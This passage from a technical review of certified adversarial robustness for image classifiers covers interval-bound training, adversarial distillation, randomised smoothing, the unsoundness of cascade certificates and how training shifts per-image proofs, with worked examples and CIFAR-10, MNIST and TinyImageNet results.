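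4. Subtract the highest possible score of each wrong label from the lowest possible score of the correct one, and compute the loss as if these were the network's real margins.
5. Change the weights to lower that loss.

The half-widths can grow quickly. A unit with weights 2 and −3 turns two inputs with half-widths of 0.1 into a sum with a half-width of 0.5. If each of seven layers widened the box fivefold, an initial half-width of 0.01 would grow to about 780. Training therefore favours networks whose weights keep the boxes small.

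At the start of training, the bounds are so loose that training on them alone often fails. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes two standard remedies, which are to mix in the loss on the unperturbed images and to start with a tiny perturbation budget ε and increase it gradually. In a recent version for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε is 0 for the first pass through the data, increases over the next 120 passes, and stays at the full budget for the rest of the 240 passes.

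Training on tighter bounds has usually worked worse than training on interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues found that one tighter method constrained the network's weights too strongly at large perturbation budgets. Mao and colleagues cite later work that attributes the worse results to abrupt changes in the loss when the weights change slightly. Interval bounds are loose but give a smoother training objective.

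Networks also adapt to the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network on interval bounds at a budget of 0.3. Interval arithmetic then failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while two methods that are usually much tighter failed to certify 65.26% and 97.77%. This doesn't contradict the ordering that Maleki and colleagues proved, because those two methods keep fewer conditions on each unit. For example, a straight-line lower limit on a unit's output can fall below zero, although the output can't. It is therefore best to try several verifiers and accept a proof from any of them.

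### Combining attacks with bounds

Interval training gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy, so newer methods also use attacks. A method called MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) · loss on attacked images + α · interval loss

Suppose the first loss is 0.5 for an image and the second is 20. The total is about 0.7 with α = 0.01 and 10.25 with α = 0.5. A small α lets the network fit the images well while still discouraging very wide boxes. The total may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low total doesn't prove that the network is robust. That is acceptable in training because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

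Other methods also combine attacks with interval bounds. SABR first finds a damaging perturbation, then computes interval bounds for a box around it that is much smaller than the full set of allowed perturbations. TAPS uses interval bounds in the first part of the network and an attack in the second, so that the bounds' overestimate of the worst-case loss partly offsets the attack's underestimate.

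Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the labels in the attack loss with the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They train a "student" network of the same design to give each attacked image the same output that the teacher gives the original. If the teacher gives a picture 85% for cat and 15% for dog, the student's attack loss is lowest when its margin between the two is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. With an ordinary label, a larger margin would always lower the loss. The interval loss is unchanged, with α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

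| Dataset | Budget | Network | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47 | 98.97 | About 0 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Student | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43 | 93.83 | About 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Student | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
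| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78 | 33.16 | About 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Student | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so its accuracies are lower throughout. The zeros for the teachers again rest on ten images each.

On MNIST, making robustness provable barely lowers accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy on unattacked images is nearly 20 percentage points below its teacher's and almost 38 points below that of a network of the same design with standard training (91.27%).

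At 8/255, a better verifier would prove the student robust on only a few more images. Attacks fail on only 36.69% of the images, and 35.84% are already proved robust, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.31 points. Any larger gain would require a network that is robust on more images.

The gap to the best adversarially trained models is much wider, at 38 points. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255 in 2024. Only about six of the 38 points are the difference between the student's proven accuracy and its teacher's accuracy under attack, and the other 32 are the difference between the teacher and Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which is far larger and was trained on far more images.

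### How much certified training has improved

The next table compares the student, called AD-CERT, with earlier methods. It gives the share of test images proved robust (%).

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 | 19.82 |
| SABR | 98.40 | 93.68 | 63.61 | 35.34 | 20.96 |
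| TAPS or a variant | 98.52 | 93.95 | 64.21 | 35.25 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | Not reported | Not reported | 64.60 | 35.52 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |
| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 | 18.18 |

Adding attacks to the training loss helps a lot at small perturbation budgets on the harder datasets, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues certified 53.97% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 33.06% at 8/255. By 2026, the share certified with ordinary ReLU networks had risen by about 11 points at 2/255 and by fewer than three at 8/255.

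SortNet, from 2022, has the best result at 8/255 because its units measure distances in a way that prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can therefore close the gap between the top two scores by at most 2ε, so the prediction is proven robust to any perturbation smaller than half that gap. SortNet does much worse than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

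A difference of half a point between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Mao and colleagues found that earlier papers had tuned their baselines poorly. On MNIST at 0.3, the published lead of MTL-IBP over plain interval training was 0.52 points, and careful tuning of both methods cut it to 0.10. AD-CERT's lead may also be partly due to its verifier, since most of the baseline figures come from tests in which Mao and colleagues used a different one.

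Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with De Palma's CC-DIST, which also learns from a robust teacher, using the same teacher, settings and verifier for both. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved robustness on 65.20% of images for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-DIST. Under attack, however, CC-DIST classified 69.97% of images correctly and AD-CERT 68.38%, so CC-DIST may be the more robust network despite having fewer proofs. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST might do better with its own.

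### Proofs from a vote under noise

Interval methods have to follow the perturbation through every layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, asks the network to label each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

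σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58, and a share of 0.70 gives 0.13.

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary from errors on noisy images. Here it gives a proof because a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving the image by a distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the label a share p of the votes, the share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Even then, the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). If p is 0.99 and σ is 0.25, the label keeps at least 87% of the votes after a move of 0.3, and at least half after a move of 0.58.

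The proof covers the result of the vote, not the network's answer to a single picture. It depends on p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so researchers run the network on 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies and use the results to estimate a cautious lower limit on p. Each proof has a small chance of being wrong because that estimate could be too high.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error. They certified 66.07% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, with an ordinary accuracy of 74.41%. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, the largest this set-up can certify. It can therefore prove robustness at 2/255 under the maximum norm, which takes a Euclidean radius of 0.435 and a vote of about 96%,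 but not at 8/255, which takes a radius of 1.74. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

### Do proofs need robustness training?

The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, but one with standard training usually misclassifies many noisy images, so p is too low to give a useful radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the network hasn't trained on noisy images. Researchers therefore normally include noisy images in training, which can lower ordinary accuracy.

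A denoiser can avoid this problem. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and others put an off-the-shelf diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. The theorem applies to the two models together as one classifier, so the proof remains valid and the classifier needs no robustness training.

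However, the denoiser was trained on noisy images, so the method moves the training on noise to a different model. The diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues also relies on a model trained to remove noise. These methods show that robustness can be proved without adversarial or certified training, but the proofs depend on the denoiser and the vote, so they don't show that an ordinary classifier on its own is robust on the same images.

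Lin and colleagues try to avoid training on noise. They replace most of the noisy copies with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image, and sample from the resulting distribution of outputs. This is much faster than ordinary smoothing, and they report higher certified accuracy. They give a theoretical justification for their certificates, but their lower bound on p accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the linear approximation.

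Those errors could be large. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 away from the original, far beyond the usual distance to the boundary. If the network's real share of votes is lower than the approximated share, the certified radius is too large. These radii are therefore weaker evidence than radii computed from actual votes.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of features. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and choose the class that fits a new picture best. The radius in the space of features then has an explicit formula,

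m / (c + √(c² + k·m))

where m is the gap between the two best scores, c is half the steepest slope of the gap, and k allows for classes with different shapes.

Suppose there is one feature, and two equally common classes are centred at 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 1 scores −1 for the first class and −25 for the second, so m is 24. With c = 6 and k = 0, the radius is 2, which is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary at 3. If the encoder stretches distances near the picture by at most a factor of 10, the radius for the picture itself is at least 0.2.

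Emmanouilidis and colleagues report competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with this method. The accuracy guarantee only requires the features to be roughly Gaussian, and it weakens gradually as they become less so. The proof for a single image depends instead on the stretching factor, and underestimating that factor would make the certified radius too large.

### Dividing the images among several networks

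A single network's predictions can be proved robust for only some images, but several networks together might cover more. In 2018 Wong and others built cascades by training each later network on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the cascade tries the networks in order and returns the first prediction that comes with a proof. If none does, it returns the last network's prediction.

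A small perturbation can change which network answers, so the method can be unsafe even though every network's proof is valid. Suppose images are single numbers and ε is 0.1. The first network switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5, and the second at 0.8.

| Input | First network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | "Dog", no proof | "Cat", proved | "Cat", proved |
| 0.62 | "Dog", proved | "Cat", proved | "Dog", proved |

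The two inputs are only 0.07 apart, yet the cascade gives them different labels and reports a proof of robustness for both. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen even when every individual proof is correct. They also designed an attack that pushes an image towards a point where an earlier network gives a wrong label with a proof of robustness, or where all the earlier networks fail to produce a proof and the last one gives a wrong label.

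The attack succeeded on up to 88% of the images that one of the 2018 cascades labelled correctly and marked as certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of only 11% under attack. In almost every test, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. The certified accuracies published for such cascades are therefore invalid.

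A valid proof has to show that perturbing the image doesn't change the cascade's final answer, whichever network gives it. With two networks, this holds if the second network's answer at the original image is proved robust and the first network gives the same label there, with or without a proof. If a perturbed image reaches the second network, it gets the same label because that network is robust around the original image. If the first network gives a proved answer for the perturbed image instead, its proof also covers the original image, so the label is again the same.

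The first network can also, on its own, protect an image whose radius is greater than 2ε, if the network's verifier is complete. Every point within ε of the image then has a radius greater than ε, so the first network always answers. Under these conditions, the first network adds only images it can protect at twice the budget.

The same problem affects a system that uses a certified network when it can prove an answer and a more accurate standard network otherwise. An attacker can perturb the image until the proof fails and the system switches to the standard network. To prove such a system robust, a verifier has to show either that the choice of network never changes within the ball or that both networks give the same label wherever they might be used. Choosing the network based on something the attacker can't alter, such as which camera took the picture, would avoid this problem.

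Maleki and colleagues try several verifiers on one network. This is safe because the choice of verifier affects whether a proof is found, but not the network's answer.

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting among networks as a sound alternative to cascades. With equal weights, the vote is provably robust whenever more than half of the networks are certified for the same label, because those votes can't change within the ball. Suppose three networks each certify two-thirds of the images. If exactly two of them certify each image, the vote certifies all the images. If their successes are independent, it certifies 74%, and if they all certify the same images, it certifies no more than one network does.

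Mao and colleagues report that certified networks share many of their mistakes, so having the networks vote may add little unless the training method makes them differ. The shared mistakes are also some evidence that certain images are hard to certify whichever method is used, although the networks compared had the same design and training data.

### Does training add proofs or exchange them?

If a looser bound proves that a network is robust on an image, a tighter bound on the same network will prove it too. Further training changes the network, so an image that was proved robust before training may not be afterward. Certified accuracy, like robust accuracy, gives only the net change, so it doesn't show how many images were lost.

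Certified radii for individual images reveal the separate gains and losses. Suppose training changes the certified radii of three images as follows.

| Image | Radius before | Radius after | Proved at 8/255 before? | Proved at 8/255 after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/255 | 12/255 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9/255 | 5/255 | Yes | No |
| C | 3/255 | 9/255 | No | Yes |

The average radius rises from 7/255 to about 8.7/255, while the certified accuracy stays at two images out of three. A reader can't tell from either number that B has lost its proof and C has gained one.

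Published accuracies for real networks also don't show whether training that raises certified accuracy preserves the existing proofs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 55.99% with interval bounds alone and 65.08% with AD-CERT. The second network could be certified on every image the first is, plus another 9.09% of the test set. It is also possible that proofs were lost for as many as 34.92% of the test images and gained for 44.01%.

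However, certified training gives up accuracy and apparent robustness on some images to make robustness provable on others. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student gained proofs of robustness for 3,584 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But it misclassified at least 1,986 unperturbed images that its teacher had labelled correctly, and attacks on it succeeded for at least 530 images that had resisted attack on the teacher.

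Jung and Szyller measured certified radii for two groups of training images. They chose the images that seemed closest to the decision boundary, gave each one the wrong label that a reference network ranked highest, and trained new networks on the altered data. They call the relabelled images canaries. The table gives the mean certified radii, measured in the Euclidean norm for smoothing and the maximum norm for the interval-based method.

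| Method | Canaries in training data | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | None | 0.455 | None |
| Smoothing | 1% | 0.449 | 0.061 |
| Smoothing | 5% | 0.443 | 0.068 |
| Interval-based | None | 0.0435 | None |
| Interval-based | 1% | 0.0459 | 0.0090 |
| Interval-based | 5% | 0.0468 | 0.0075 |

No attack succeeded within a certified radius, as expected if the proofs are sound. The canaries' radii were five to seven times smaller than those of ordinary images, and about 4.6% of the canaries in the interval-based networks had a radius of zero.

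This doesn't settle whether training protects some images at the expense of others. The canaries were already fragile, and their new labels conflicted with those of similar pictures. The averages for ordinary images barely changed, but gains and losses can cancel out in an average. For one adversarially trained network, Jung and Szyller also tested equally fragile images with their correct labels. When the network gave such an image the runner-up label, an even smaller perturbation was enough to restore the correct one (2.82/255 on average, against 3.87/255 for the canaries). Much of the canaries' weakness therefore probably comes from which images they chose rather than from the relabelling.

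Their method for choosing canaries also gives some evidence about whether fragility belongs to the image. They trained three adversarial reference networks from different random starts and used each to estimate how close every training image was to the boundary. The rank correlations between the networks' estimates were about 0.88, but any two networks' lists of the 500 most fragile images had only 125 to 134 images in common. That is far more than the five or so expected by chance. Still, about three-quarters of the images on each list depended on the random start, although the design, training method and data were all the same.
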